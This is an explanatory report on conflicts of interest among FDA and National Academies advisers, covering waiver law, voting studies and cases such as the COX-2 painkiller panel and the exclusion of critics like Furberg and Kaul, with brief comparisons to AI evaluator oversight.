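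The FDA has trouble finding experts without industry ties. FDA staff and former committee members interviewed for a 2008 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, generally agreed that the agency and industry were after the same leading researchers. An earlier study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the law treated so many relationships as conflicts that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched". Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* gives the example of a specialist who has helped to lead a trial and is one of the few experts in the world on a rare disease. Excluding her might leave the committee with no one who has treated patients with that disease.

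### From the disclosure form to the waiver

An academic who joins a committee becomes a special government employee, a category for people who work for the federal government no more than 130 days a year. This status puts a part-time adviser under the same criminal law as a full-time official.

Before each meeting, members report their finances to the FDA on Form 3410. The form covers investments, jobs, patents, research contracts and grants, and consulting or speaking work in the previous 12 months (Lurie and colleagues, 2006, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*). The FDA then compares the answers with the products on the agenda.

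*Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for officials to take part personally and substantially in a matter that would affect their own finances. The rule also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, an organisation the official helps to direct, or one with which they are negotiating a job. A university's contract with a drug company can therefore disqualify one of its professors, even if the professor gets none of the money. The EU's rules for its AI panel are looser on this point.

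The FDA can lift the bar with a waiver. For ordinary employees, it must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. For committee members, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* allows it to certify instead that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. A member with a large interest could therefore qualify if the FDA needed them badly enough, so the decision depends heavily on who else is available.

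Section 712 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*) requires the FDA to post the type, nature and size of the financial interest on its website at least 15 days before the meeting, along with its reasons for the waiver. If the FDA learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it may post later, but no later than the day of the meeting. The meeting transcript must include the same information. Critics therefore usually have two weeks to object while the FDA can still change who votes.

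The FDA does not post many ties on its website. Some relationships are not criminal conflicts of interest but make a member look partial, such as an active role in a charity that the drug's manufacturer funds. Under a separate rule, the FDA can authorise these members to take part with what it calls a Section 502 waiver. The FDA issues such waivers at 27% of meetings and has never posted one, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026).

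Kanter and Mankowitz looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the organisation took money from the company whose drug was under review. Members are supposed to report these relationships under "Other Involvements" on Form 3410, a section that takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy organisations. The FDA may have known about all of these relationships or hardly any. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest*, a more recent review covering the period to May 2025, also urged the agency to publish more about how it manages conflicts.

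Officials may also stop disclosing details that the rules don't require. Until 2002, an official typically opened a meeting by announcing that a member had a waiver, without further details. New guidance then required officials to disclose the dollar range of the tie and whether it was to the product's manufacturer or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance soon rose to at least 94%. But the guidance did not require officials to name the competitor, and the share of disclosures that named one fell from 54% to 1%.

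### The cap on waivers

Congress tightened the system in 2007. Under the amendments, which the FDA's *Conflicts of Interest* page reproduces, the FDA could grant a waiver only if the committee needed it for "essential expertise". Congress also capped the share of seats at committee meetings that could be filled using a waiver or similar exception. The cap for fiscal 2008 was 95% of the fiscal 2007 rate, and it fell by five points a year to 75% of that rate in fiscal 2012. If 10% of seats had needed a waiver in 2007, the limit would have been 9.5% in 2008 and 7.5% in 2012.

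In 2012 Congress repealed both the cap and the "essential expertise" test, effective that October, but left the section 208 tests in place. It also told the FDA to report how many of the people it contacted could not serve because of a conflict. *Conflict of Interest Reform*, from the drug-regulation trade publication the Pink Sheet, suggested that the repeal would make it easier to fill empty seats.

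The vacancy figures at first appear to confirm this. FDA (2017), the agency's report to Congress on fiscal 2016, gives a vacancy rate of 35% for fiscal 2008, the cap's first year. The rate was as high as 24% in fiscal 2012, and according to the Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* it had dropped to 14% a year after the repeal. The later figures, from the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2022’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, complicate the story:

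| Fiscal year | Ceiling on waivers | Vacant seats | Waivers granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 95% of the 2007 rate | 35% | – |
| 2012 | 75% of the 2007 rate | Up to 24% | 1% of participants or fewer |
| 2013 | None | 14% | 1% of participants or fewer |
| 2016 | None | 11% | 8 (0.76% of participants) |
| 2021 | None | 21% | 26 |
| 2022 | None | 14% | 22 (3.8% of participants) |

Vacancies fell by almost a third while the cap was tightening. They rose back to 21% in 2021, after the cap was repealed, mainly because the centre for medical devices had 85 empty seats. The FDA had been granting waivers to 1% of participants or fewer since fiscal 2009, and it continued to do so for four years after the repeal. By then its own caution probably limited waivers more than the law did, since officials have to defend each waiver in public and get little credit for a well-chosen panel.

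The numbers of people who could not serve also suggest that conflicts were a fairly small part of the recruitment problem. In fiscal 2016, the FDA contacted 1,770 people about serving at meetings. It lost 91 of them to potential conflicts and 638, seven times as many, for other reasons. In fiscal 2022 it lost 54 of 819 to conflicts and 193 for other reasons. (The FDA's *Advisory Committee Research, Reports, and Announcements* page lists errata for the 2016 to 2023 reports, so small changes between years may not mean much.)

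These counts understate the loss, because experts who know they have a conflict may never apply, and staff who know about it may never contact them. Vacancy rates can overstate the loss, because the FDA can fill gaps on a standing committee with temporary voting members. Temporary members made up 42% of the participants at the 83 meetings that GAO reviewed for its 2008 report.

Conflicts of interest also affect some committees far more than the averages suggest. For a May 2016 meeting of its circulatory devices panel, the FDA contacted 34 people and lost 14 (41%) to conflicts, compared with 5% across the agency that year. At a two-day meeting on children's cancer drugs the following month, four of the 16 participants needed waivers, half of the agency's total for the year. Lurie and colleagues found similar variation among drug committees in the early 2000s. The share of appearances by members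 and voting consultants with a declared conflict ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. The share was 20% or less on seven of the 16 committees, which the researchers took as evidence that the FDA could find unconflicted experts if it tried hard enough. That may not be true in some fields, such as heart devices.

The clearest example of lost expertise is a 2005 meeting on muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. One question was whether the drug damaged the heart, but no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Vacancy rates don't measure this kind of loss, since a full panel can still lack the one specialist it needs. The 2007 law sensibly allowed waivers that let someone join the discussion without voting. But these waivers also counted toward the cap, so each one the FDA granted left fewer for voting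 members.

### The 2005 vote on painkillers

A case in February 2005, two years before the cap, did more than any other to make waivers controversial. A panel of 32 voters considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, after evidence that such drugs could cause heart attacks. Pfizer was selling two of them, Celebrex and Bextra. Merck had withdrawn the third, Vioxx, the previous autumn, and the panel had to say whether it should be allowed back on the market.

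Ten of the voters had received consulting fees from one or more of the manufacturers. The New York Times separated their votes from everyone else's, and Lurie and colleagues cite its analysis:

| Drug | Full panel (for–against) | Ten members with ties | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Two members abstained on Bextra. Over the three drugs, the ten members with ties cast 93% of their votes in favour, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the ten, the panel would have voted against Bextra and Vioxx. Both drugs would also have lost if the ten had voted in the same proportions as their colleagues, because about four of them would then have supported each drug.

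The votes do not look much like members repaying a particular client. Vioxx competed with Pfizer's two drugs, so anyone who consulted only for Pfizer had a reason to vote against it, yet the members with ties split nine to one on Vioxx, just as they did on Bextra. Perhaps several had worked for both Pfizer and Merck, which made Vioxx, or perhaps doctors who consult for drug companies tend to be more optimistic about drugs in general.

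The FDA did not follow the panel's advice on Bextra and asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug that April, so the ten votes changed the advice but did not keep the drug on the market. The agency had also tried to keep Curt Furberg, a drug-safety researcher, off the same panel because of a view he had published, while letting the consultants vote.

### Votes across many meetings

The painkiller panel attracted attention because its result was striking, so it is a poor guide to what normally happens. To measure the usual effect, Peter Lurie and his colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reviewed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but recusals accounted for only 1% of members' appearances.

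The analysis of votes covered one yes-or-no question about a specific product from each of 76 meetings. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, and left it unchanged at four. No result changed from yes to no or the reverse.

They then compared individual voters within the same meeting. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with a tie to a competitor were 20% more likely to support it, the opposite of what their financial interest would suggest. Members with a tie to the drug's own manufacturer appeared less likely to support it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was compatible with anything from a strong bias against the drug to a fairly strong one in its favour. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened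 out the worst ties to manufacturers, or that any tie might signal a friendly attitude to industry.

They overstated what the 10% figure meant in one place, writing that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. The figure came from comparing individual votes. One person's slightly higher chance of voting yes seldom changes a meeting's outcome, as their own recount showed.

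Both sides welcomed parts of the study. The agency's supporters praised it as proof that the conflict policies were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The recount is more credible because it came from Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure in 2001 and had no reason to play down the problem. A larger 2009 study by the consultancy ERG for the FDA, which partly used Lurie's data, found no statistically significant link between ties and votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

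Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who later wrote the study of patient representatives under the name Kanter, analysed much more data in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

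Her results are odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of a member who has no ties. Members with ties only to the sponsor had a ratio of 1.49, which would raise a 50% chance of voting yes to about 60%. This matches the ten-percentage-point difference Kanter gave in a later talk, covered in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had a ratio of 4.97, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%. Members who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it also voted more favourably. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had a ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

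The study does not show that ties to several companies cancel out. It detected no bias among members with several ties, but the published p-value implies that the true ratio for these members could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, so several ties may be no safer than one. This matters for AI oversight because an evaluator such as Gray Swan or METR typically works with several rival labs. The study gives much better support to the narrower finding that a seat on one company's advisory board is a warning sign.

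None of these studies can show that money changed anyone's vote. Companies have good reason to hire consultants who already think well of their products. An expert who has spent years on a drug may also have seen it help patients, and may vote for it for that reason. Either would produce the same correlation as payments that changed votes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what members thought before the first payment, which Form 3410 doesn't collect.

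The studies also don't show which votes were right. If members without ties were too cautious, a higher yes rate among members with ties could be an improvement. Testing this would require following the drugs for years to see whether members with ties had more often supported ones that proved dangerous or useless. A respected specialist with ties can also persuade colleagues who have none, in which case comparing the votes of the two groups within a meeting would understate the specialist's influence.

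Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on members' votes, but much more consistent evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Some studies suggested that conflicts among committee members had become less common after the 2007 law, but there was no such decline among speakers. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but, according to PharmaVoice, does not require it. A company can still pay for a grateful patient to travel to a meeting and testify, even if it cannot get its consultant onto the committee.

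### Payments after the vote

Form 3410 can't cover payments made after an adviser files it. The Hospitalist's *Conflicts of interest among FDA advisers* summarises a 2018 investigation in Science of advisers' finances after they had voted. Charles Piller and his colleagues searched a federal database of industry payments for 107 physicians who had served on FDA committees between 2013 and 2016. Forty had since received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Twenty-six had received more than $100,000, and seven more than $1 million. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2019 paper that cites the investigation, gives the number who received any such payment as 66.

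These sums include money for research, which usually pays for staff and trials rather than going to the physician personally. They also include money from competitors, who had no obvious reason to reward a vote for somebody else's drug. Since drug companies want the same experts as the FDA, many of these physicians would have attracted funding without joining a committee. Comparing them with equally prominent physicians who had not served would help to show how much of the money was connected with the vote.

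Still, the prospect of such payments could influence an adviser. Section 208 covers a member who is already negotiating a job, but not one who only hopes for an offer. A cooling-off period would close that gap. But if it barred payments from the sponsor for a year after the vote, a specialist might have to turn down the next major trial in their field because of a day or two of committee work.

Piller's team also found payments that the FDA could have caught. Of the 17 advisers who earned the most afterwards, 11 had support from competing companies during their service or in the year before, and five had support from the manufacturer. The FDA had neither disclosed these ties nor issued waivers for them. It may have decided that they did not count as conflicts, or it may not have known about them. The agency refused to release the disclosure forms, as it had when Lurie and colleagues asked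 for them more than a decade earlier. Outsiders could find the payments only because Congress had required companies to report them. Such independent records are a useful check on a system that otherwise relies on what members choose to disclose.

### Fewer meetings and a dismissed committee

In 2025 the FDA said it would limit the appointment of people who work for the companies it regulates. Industry representatives on its committees already had no vote, so this is a smaller reform than it sounds. The studies describe voting members with consulting fees and research contracts, who are mostly academics and doctors, and the limit does not affect them. Removing the industry representative may make a committee look more independent, but it also removes the only member whose interest was clear to everyone in the room.

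A bigger change is that the committees now meet much less often. They met 64 times in fiscal 2016 and 35 times in fiscal 2022. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen newsletter, counted 38 meetings in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said of committee reviews of individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed," and complained about the work they caused. He later seemed to retreat from this, and resigned in November over an unrelated matter. But BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) cited analysts at the bank Jefferies who said the agency had decided in September to phase out meetings on individual drugs. In Roll Call's *Top-down approach has Congress AWOL on FDA, experts say* (2026), Reshma Ramachandran, a physician and health researcher at Yale, said the FDA was engaging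 with the public much less than usual before making policy.

Conflict statistics can't measure this change. A committee that never meets needs no waivers, so the FDA could report a perfect record on conflicts while getting no outside advice. Some candour is also lost, because at a public meeting the agency has to explain its reasoning in front of people who can criticise it.

The FDA has also convened expert panels outside the committee system. FDA (2025) announced one for October of that year on the causes and treatment of food allergies and current health guidelines. The notice did not explain how the agency had checked the panellists for conflicts. Section 712 applies only to committees covered by the federal law on advisory committees, so it does not require the FDA to post waivers for members of panels outside that law or include them in its annual count. This limits the value of the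 committee rules if officials can get advice from such panels instead. The agency may well screen the panellists carefully, but the public has no way to check.

In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of a committee outside the FDA, the one that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, as PharmaVoice reported. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and argued that replacing every member would restore public trust.

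The records of the FDA's own vaccine committee, a separate body under the same criminal law, suggest how such a charge could be tested. That committee met eight times in fiscal 2022. Across those meetings, the FDA approached possible participants 209 times, and 28 of those approaches failed because of potential conflicts, about twice the rate for the agency as a whole. Five of the 160 resulting attendances needed a waiver. These figures don't cover the 17 people Kennedy dismissed, but they show that screening for a vaccine committee can be strict. A critic who thinks the screening failed can look up who received a waiver, for what interest, and why.

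A conflict under section 208 always involves a particular person, interest and decision. A member who has run trials for one vaccine manufacturer has a conflict when the committee votes on that company's vaccine, and perhaps on a competitor's, but not necessarily on anything else. The normal response is to keep the member out of that vote. Even if several of the 17 had serious ties, that would not have been a reason to dismiss colleagues who had none.

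If nearly every leading expert has had some connection with industry, an official who wants to dismiss a committee for other reasons can always cite a past conflict of interest. This pretext would be harder to use if the official had to name each member's interest, explain why recusal would not be enough, and publish the same information about the replacements.

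## FDA advisers excluded for views they had published

FDA waivers cover financial conflicts, but the agency has also kept advisers off committees because of views they had expressed, which its officials call an "intellectual conflict of interest" or "intellectual bias". In *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, a feature for the medical journal The BMJ, Lenzer (2016) traced the practice to federal regulations that let an agency exclude someone whose impartiality a reasonable person would probably question. Officials have to decide whether a scientist with a published finding is partial or just well informed. In two well-known cases, they later changed their minds.

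### Curt Furberg and Bextra

Curt Furberg, a professor of public health at Wake Forest University, had served on the FDA's drug safety committee since 2001. In October 2004 the FDA invited him to join the panel that would consider Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra the following February. In early November his analysis of Bextra, which suggested that the drug doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, was discussed at a heart conference. The New York Times quoted him as saying that Bextra was no different from Vioxx and that "Pfizer is trying to suppress that information." On 11 November an FDA official called to withdraw the invitation.

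Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the FDA's drug office, defended the decision to exclude Furberg. She argued that it would be hard to expect objectivity from someone who had expressed a point of view, "and especially written a paper on it", according to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Member Removed from Review of COX-2 Inhibitors*. But NBC News' *FDA bars critic from meeting* reports that she also called these "tough calls" and said the FDA might reconsider if it couldn't find anyone else with his expertise. Furberg replied that he was probably the person most qualified to comment on the data.

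Pfizer denied any part in his removal, and the FDA said its own committee staff had raised the question. But one of Pfizer's medical directors did attack his work, telling Newsweek that his analysis with a colleague had improperly pooled heart surgery patients with arthritis patients, who were at lower risk. Pfizer's own analysis of 8,000 patients showed no effect. This was a scientific disagreement, and the panel would have to weigh both analyses.

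The FDA then backed down and formally invited Furberg again, along with the whole drug safety committee instead of the two members it had originally wanted, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA COX-2 Review Will Include Input From Furberg*. Between his removal and the meeting, Furberg published more criticism of the drugs. In January he and his colleagues wrote in the journal Circulation that doctors should avoid Bextra or use it only as a last resort, according to Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Editorial Urges “Black-Box” Warning for Bextra and Celebrex* (2005). On the eve of the meeting, the New England Journal of Medicine released another of his editorials, which called for low doses and short courses of all such drugs.

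At the meeting, Furberg said he was "troubled by some inconsistencies" in Pfizer's documents. Another member, Byron Cryer, shared his suspicion and called parts of the company's presentations "misleading". The panel narrowly supported keeping Bextra on sale, and would have done so whichever way Furberg voted. Bextra was withdrawn that April, which supports his concern about the drug but doesn't show whether he considered Pfizer's analysis fairly.

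### Sanjay Kaul and prasugrel

Sanjay Kaul, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center who specialises in evaluating clinical trials, was a voting member of the FDA's heart drugs committee. In November 2008 he gave several conference presentations on prasugrel, a blood thinner that Eli Lilly had developed with Daiichi Sankyo. Prasugrel lowers the risk of heart attack in patients with acute heart problems but raises the risk of internal bleeding. Kaul criticised Lilly's evidence and predicted that the drug would be a "niche" product at best, while others expected it to earn about $1 billion a year.

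The committee was due to review prasugrel on 3 February 2009. Four days before the meeting, Lilly called the FDA and suggested that Kaul had an "intellectual bias". Two days later, the FDA told him not to come. The nine members who attended voted unanimously for the drug.

Later that month Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug division, admitted that the agency had been wrong to exclude Kaul. *FDA Admits Error In Barring Doctor From Panel* (Perrone, 2009) reports her explanation that lower-level officials had decided it was too late to assess Lilly's complaint properly, and so had excluded him without consulting their superiors. The FDA had since concluded that Kaul did not have an unreasonable bias.

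Lenzer reports Woodcock's explanation differently. In this version, Lilly's call had nothing to do with the exclusion, and the FDA's mistake was to screen Kaul for financial conflicts but not intellectual ones. That would call for checking for bias earlier, which could mean excluding more people like Kaul, whereas if officials had acted on an unchecked complaint, the FDA needed a better way of handling complaints. The agency did change its screening, and Woodcock said she could "pretty confidently" promise that nothing of the kind would happen again.

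Kaul's vote could not have changed the result, since nine to one is still a large majority, but the meeting lost his questions. Public Citizen complained in its *Letter to FDA About Safety of Prasugrel (Effient)* that his removal had "significantly limited" critical discussion, and that nobody from the drug safety committee had attended. The cardiologist Steven Nissen said in MM&M, a trade magazine, that one person would not dominate a panel's thinking. Two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, demanded an explanation from the FDA and Lilly, as BioCentury's *Daiichi Sankyo, Eli Lilly cardiovascular news* (2009) reported. Kaul stayed on the committee and later took part in all three of its reviews of rivaroxaban, another anti-clotting drug.

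### The aducanumab advisers

Furberg and Kaul had published before their meetings, whereas the advisers on aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, voted before they published. In November 2020, 10 of the committee's 11 members voted against recommending the drug. The FDA's presentation had largely supported Biogen. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided", according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, and objected that an FDA statistician who had analysed the data carefully had not been given a presentation of his own.

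At the end of March 2021, before the FDA had decided, Emerson and two other members, Caleb Alexander and Aaron Kesselheim, set out their objections in the medical journal JAMA. At the meeting, Emerson had compared Biogen's analysis to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes. Fierce Biotech's *FDA advisers tear apart case for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab* noted that the JAMA article made the same point in more technical language. Biogen's case relied on analyses it had chosen after seeing the trial results, and a company that runs enough of these can usually find one that favours its drug.

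Most of the FDA's conflict rules barely applied to such an article. They govern who may take part in a meeting, and these three had already taken part. The section 208 test concerns money, and officials apply the reasonable-person test when they choose a panel. The arguments had also been aired at the November meeting, so the three could repeat them without revealing anything confidential.

Custom was the stronger restraint. Peter Pitts, who had until recently been in charge of the FDA's advisory committees, told NBC News in 2004 that members were "usually trained not to be public with their opinions" about matters before their committees. BioWorld's *FDA adcom members argue against aducanumab in JAMA editorial* called the JAMA article "an unusual move". But the committee had already finished its work on aducanumab. The FDA could still have treated the article as grounds for excluding its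 authors if the drug had come back to the committee.

The article did not stop the FDA from approving aducanumab in June 2021. Three committee members then resigned (McGrail, 2021, *3 FDA Committee Members Resign Over Alzheimer's Drug Approval*). Because the critics had published their reasons before the approval, nobody could dismiss them as hindsight. The Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* reports that Alexander later used the case to argue against briefing documents that the FDA and a company write together. The head of the FDA's cancer centre wanted to make such documents standard for his own committee. A public argument about how the agency runs its meetings was a modest result, but the FDA's favourable presentation would have met less opposition if the critics had stayed silent after the vote.

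### Whether an opinion is a conflict

Bero and Grundy (2016) argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* that institutions should stop treating opinions like payments. If every belief, school of thought and past paper counts as a conflict, everyone has one, and officials may conclude that they can only disclose conflicts. Excluding people with known views also favors people who have views but call themselves neutral. Bero and Grundy cited a 2005 Scottish case against Imperial Tobacco, in which the judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than unpaid experts who had spent their careers on the subject.

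They offered three tests for a conflict of interest. A person could in theory get rid of it, for instance by selling shares, whereas nobody can get rid of their training. It pushes judgement in a predictable direction, as industry funding pushes research towards the sponsor's product. It can also affect many people, because a company can pay many researchers at once.

The last test is the most persuasive. Furberg was one voter among 32, while ten of the others had consulted for the drugs' manufacturers. The test of whether a conflict can be eliminated is weaker, because an adviser can sell shares but cannot undo last year's consulting fee, which Bero and Grundy would certainly want disclosed.

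Bero and Grundy's tests also conflict when researchers judge their own findings. Furberg couldn't undo his Bextra analysis, so on the first test it was only an interest, but it was easy to predict which way it would bias him. Bero and Grundy say the direction of such bias is unpredictable because scientists seek fame on both sides of a question. That is true of scientists in general, but the direction is predictable once a particular scientist has published an answer. They also accept that people typically step aside when a collaborator's grant application comes up, and it would be strange to be less strict about people reviewing a study they worked on, which they list as only an interest.

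People who take non-financial conflicts more seriously have a reasonable argument but less evidence. Marc Rodwin, a legal scholar, divides conflicts of interest into incentives and conflicting loyalties, and *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* gives allegiance to a viewpoint as an example of the latter. *Understanding “interests”*, a historical study of the idea in medicine, describes growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems for doctors and researchers, but notes that fewer studies have measured these interests than financial ones. A review by the same team found that many people writing in health journals believe these conflicts are a problem, but it doesn't show how often an opinion distorts a decision.

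Guideline panels, which tell doctors how to treat a disease, should be a good place to look for bias, because their members often assess research that they or their colleagues published. But a correlation between members' past papers and their votes would not be enough to show bias, since someone who writes that a drug is dangerous and later votes against it is being consistent. Researchers would have to find cases where new evidence should have changed a member's mind and didn't. Bias from payments is easier to study, because a consulting fee is not a reason to think that a drug works, whereas an adviser's paper may contain evidence that it does.

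Grundy, Mayes and colleagues (2020), in *Conflict of interest as ethical shorthand*, examined 99 articles and 20 policies and interviewed 16 people. They warned that a broad definition of conflict of interest may shut out diverse perspectives. Bero and Grundy instead propose asking prospective panel members for a written statement of their views and background, choosing people who disagree, and publishing a summary of the statements with the panel's decisions. This works well for opinions, but a member could still vote on the quality of their own study.

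### Views, reputations and one's own study

In December 2011, less than 48 hours before a meeting on the contraceptives Yaz and Yasmin, the FDA told Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen that he had an intellectual conflict because his organisation's newsletter had rated both drugs "do not use". It then offered him a seat without a vote, which he refused. In his statement, *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting*, Wolfe pointed out that doctors on the panel had probably already decided whether to prescribe the pills. They too had formed opinions and acted on them, but had not published them in a newsletter.

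Wolfe had stepped aside from four earlier reviews because Public Citizen had petitions before the FDA to ban the drugs involved. A petitioner who votes is judging their own request to the agency, which isn't true of someone who has only published a warning.

An adviser should not be penalized simply for holding a view. Kaul had studied someone else's trials and found weaknesses in them, which is what the FDA had appointed him to do. The appointing body can balance his view by inviting an equally competent person who disagrees.

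An adviser who has staked their reputation on a view needs more attention, because changing their mind would be embarrassing. Furberg had used the country's best-known newspaper to accuse a company of suppressing evidence. The aducanumab critics took a similar risk by publishing in JAMA. Such an adviser can still vote, but should first state publicly what evidence would change their mind. Alexander came close to this in Healio's *Questions remain about the efficacy, safety of aducanumab for AD* (2021), where he said that no number of after-the-fact analyses could replace new, well-controlled trials. If Biogen had then run such a trial and it had succeeded, people could have asked him whether the result changed his mind.

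Advisers should recuse themselves from judging their own studies, and the National Academies have a rule on reviewing one's own work. Furberg was right that few people knew more about his Bextra analysis. That was a good reason to have him present it and answer questions, but not to let him help decide whether it was better than Pfizer's. A sensible compromise would have been to let him vote on Vioxx and leave the Bextra vote to the others. The FDA seems never to have tried this, and instead went from excluding him entirely to giving him a full vote.

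### When the company objects

Lilly said it had merely made the FDA aware of Kaul's history. A company may know something relevant about an adviser, and officials should be willing to hear it. But Lilly had no reason to report a cardiologist who had praised prasugrel too warmly. The makers of Plavix, the rival drug, might have, because they had $4.9 billion a year in American sales to protect. If the FDA acted on everyone's complaints, it would lose both its informed supporters and its informed critics.

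In practice the critics seem to have suffered more. Lenzer describes how the FDA's medical officers rejected Menaflex, an artificial knee part made by ReGen, three times. ReGen insisted that the officers were biased and demanded a new hearing. The FDA excluded them from the new panel and then cleared the device. The FDA also denied Wolfe a vote but let five people with current or pending ties to the pill's manufacturer take part. That panel voted 15 to 11 that the pill's benefits outweighed its harms.

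Lenzer asked the FDA for an example of an adviser it had barred for supporting a product. The agency said the names were confidential, and it did not answer when she asked whether it had ever barred one. Its silence is suspicious but doesn't prove that it never had, so Bero and Grundy went too far when they cited her article as finding that the FDA had never excluded a supporter. Lenzer wrote that every exclusion she described had led to a decision in industry's favour. Furberg's did not, because the FDA reinstated him and then removed Bextra from the market.

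In 2016 the FDA drafted guidance on advisers who appear partial but have no financial conflict. According to Inside Health Policy, officials would weigh the need for the adviser against the doubts a reasonable person would have about the adviser's impartiality, much as they do for waivers. Public Citizen objected in its *Comments on the FDA’s Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues* that the draft never mentioned "intellectual bias", although the FDA routinely screened advisers for it. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026, so an adviser who wants to publish has no settled rule to consult.

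The timing of an objection may matter as much as the definition of bias. Critics of a financial waiver usually have time to respond before the meeting, but Lilly complained so late that officials excluded Kaul before anyone had decided whether the complaint was justified. The FDA could set a deadline for objections, publish each one with the adviser's reply, and keep advisers on the panel unless it finds a reason to remove them. Lilly had to persuade a regulator to exclude Kaul, whereas OpenAI can itself refuse to approve a Transluce employee who wants to assess its models on site.

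## National Academies committees: balancing opinions, excluding interests

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine usually don't treat a published opinion as a conflict of interest, a question the FDA has never settled. The Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that work under a charter Congress granted in 1863, and they advise the government on subjects from drug prices to climate change. For each study they appoint a temporary committee of unpaid experts, who review the evidence and agree on a report. The Academies allow experts with strong opinions to join and try to balance them with members who think differently. They exclude experts whose finances the report could directly affect, unless they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

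### What section 15 requires

In 1997, Congress added section 15 to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which now appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. The section puts pressure on the Academies by barring their main customers, federal agencies, from using the advice of a committee they commissioned unless the committee was free of government control and the Academies followed certain rules in appointing and running it.

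The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they plan to appoint and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable. They must make their "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict, unless the conflict is unavoidable and disclosed. Sessions at which outsiders present evidence are normally open. The committee can deliberate in private, but the Academies must publish a brief summary of who attended and what they discussed. After the report appears, the Academies must name its main outside reviewers.

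The Academies make most of the difficult judgements themselves. They decide whether a conflict is unavoidable and whether a committee is balanced, since the law requires it to be fairly balanced "as determined by the Academy". Section 15 applies only to studies under an agreement with a federal agency. But according to the National Academies' project page *Corrections and Retractions*, all their advisory studies follow policies designed to comply with section 15, so privately funded studies follow the same rules by choice.

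### The 2003 policy and its replacement

The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) governed study committees for most of two decades. According to POGO (2021), a watchdog group, the Academies brought in a new policy in September 2021. They changed it again in January 2025, and the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* from that month shows how far the rules have moved:

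| Interest or activity | 2003 policy | 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a conflict | Financial or other interest that could impair objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage | Current financial interest that the committee's work could affect directly and predictably |
| Financial ties that have ended | Not a conflict | Public disclosure for five years |
| Leading a group that holds a fixed position on the issue | Possible conflict | Public disclosure |
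| Papers and public statements that take a position | Possible bias, with disclosures kept confidential | Public disclosure for five years |

The new rules require much more disclosure of what members have published. Candidates must list articles, books, opinion pieces, testimony, speeches and social media posts that take a position on a central issue. The Academies publish this information when they announce the committee and in its report. The EU's AI panel, by contrast, has no specific rule on members' own papers.

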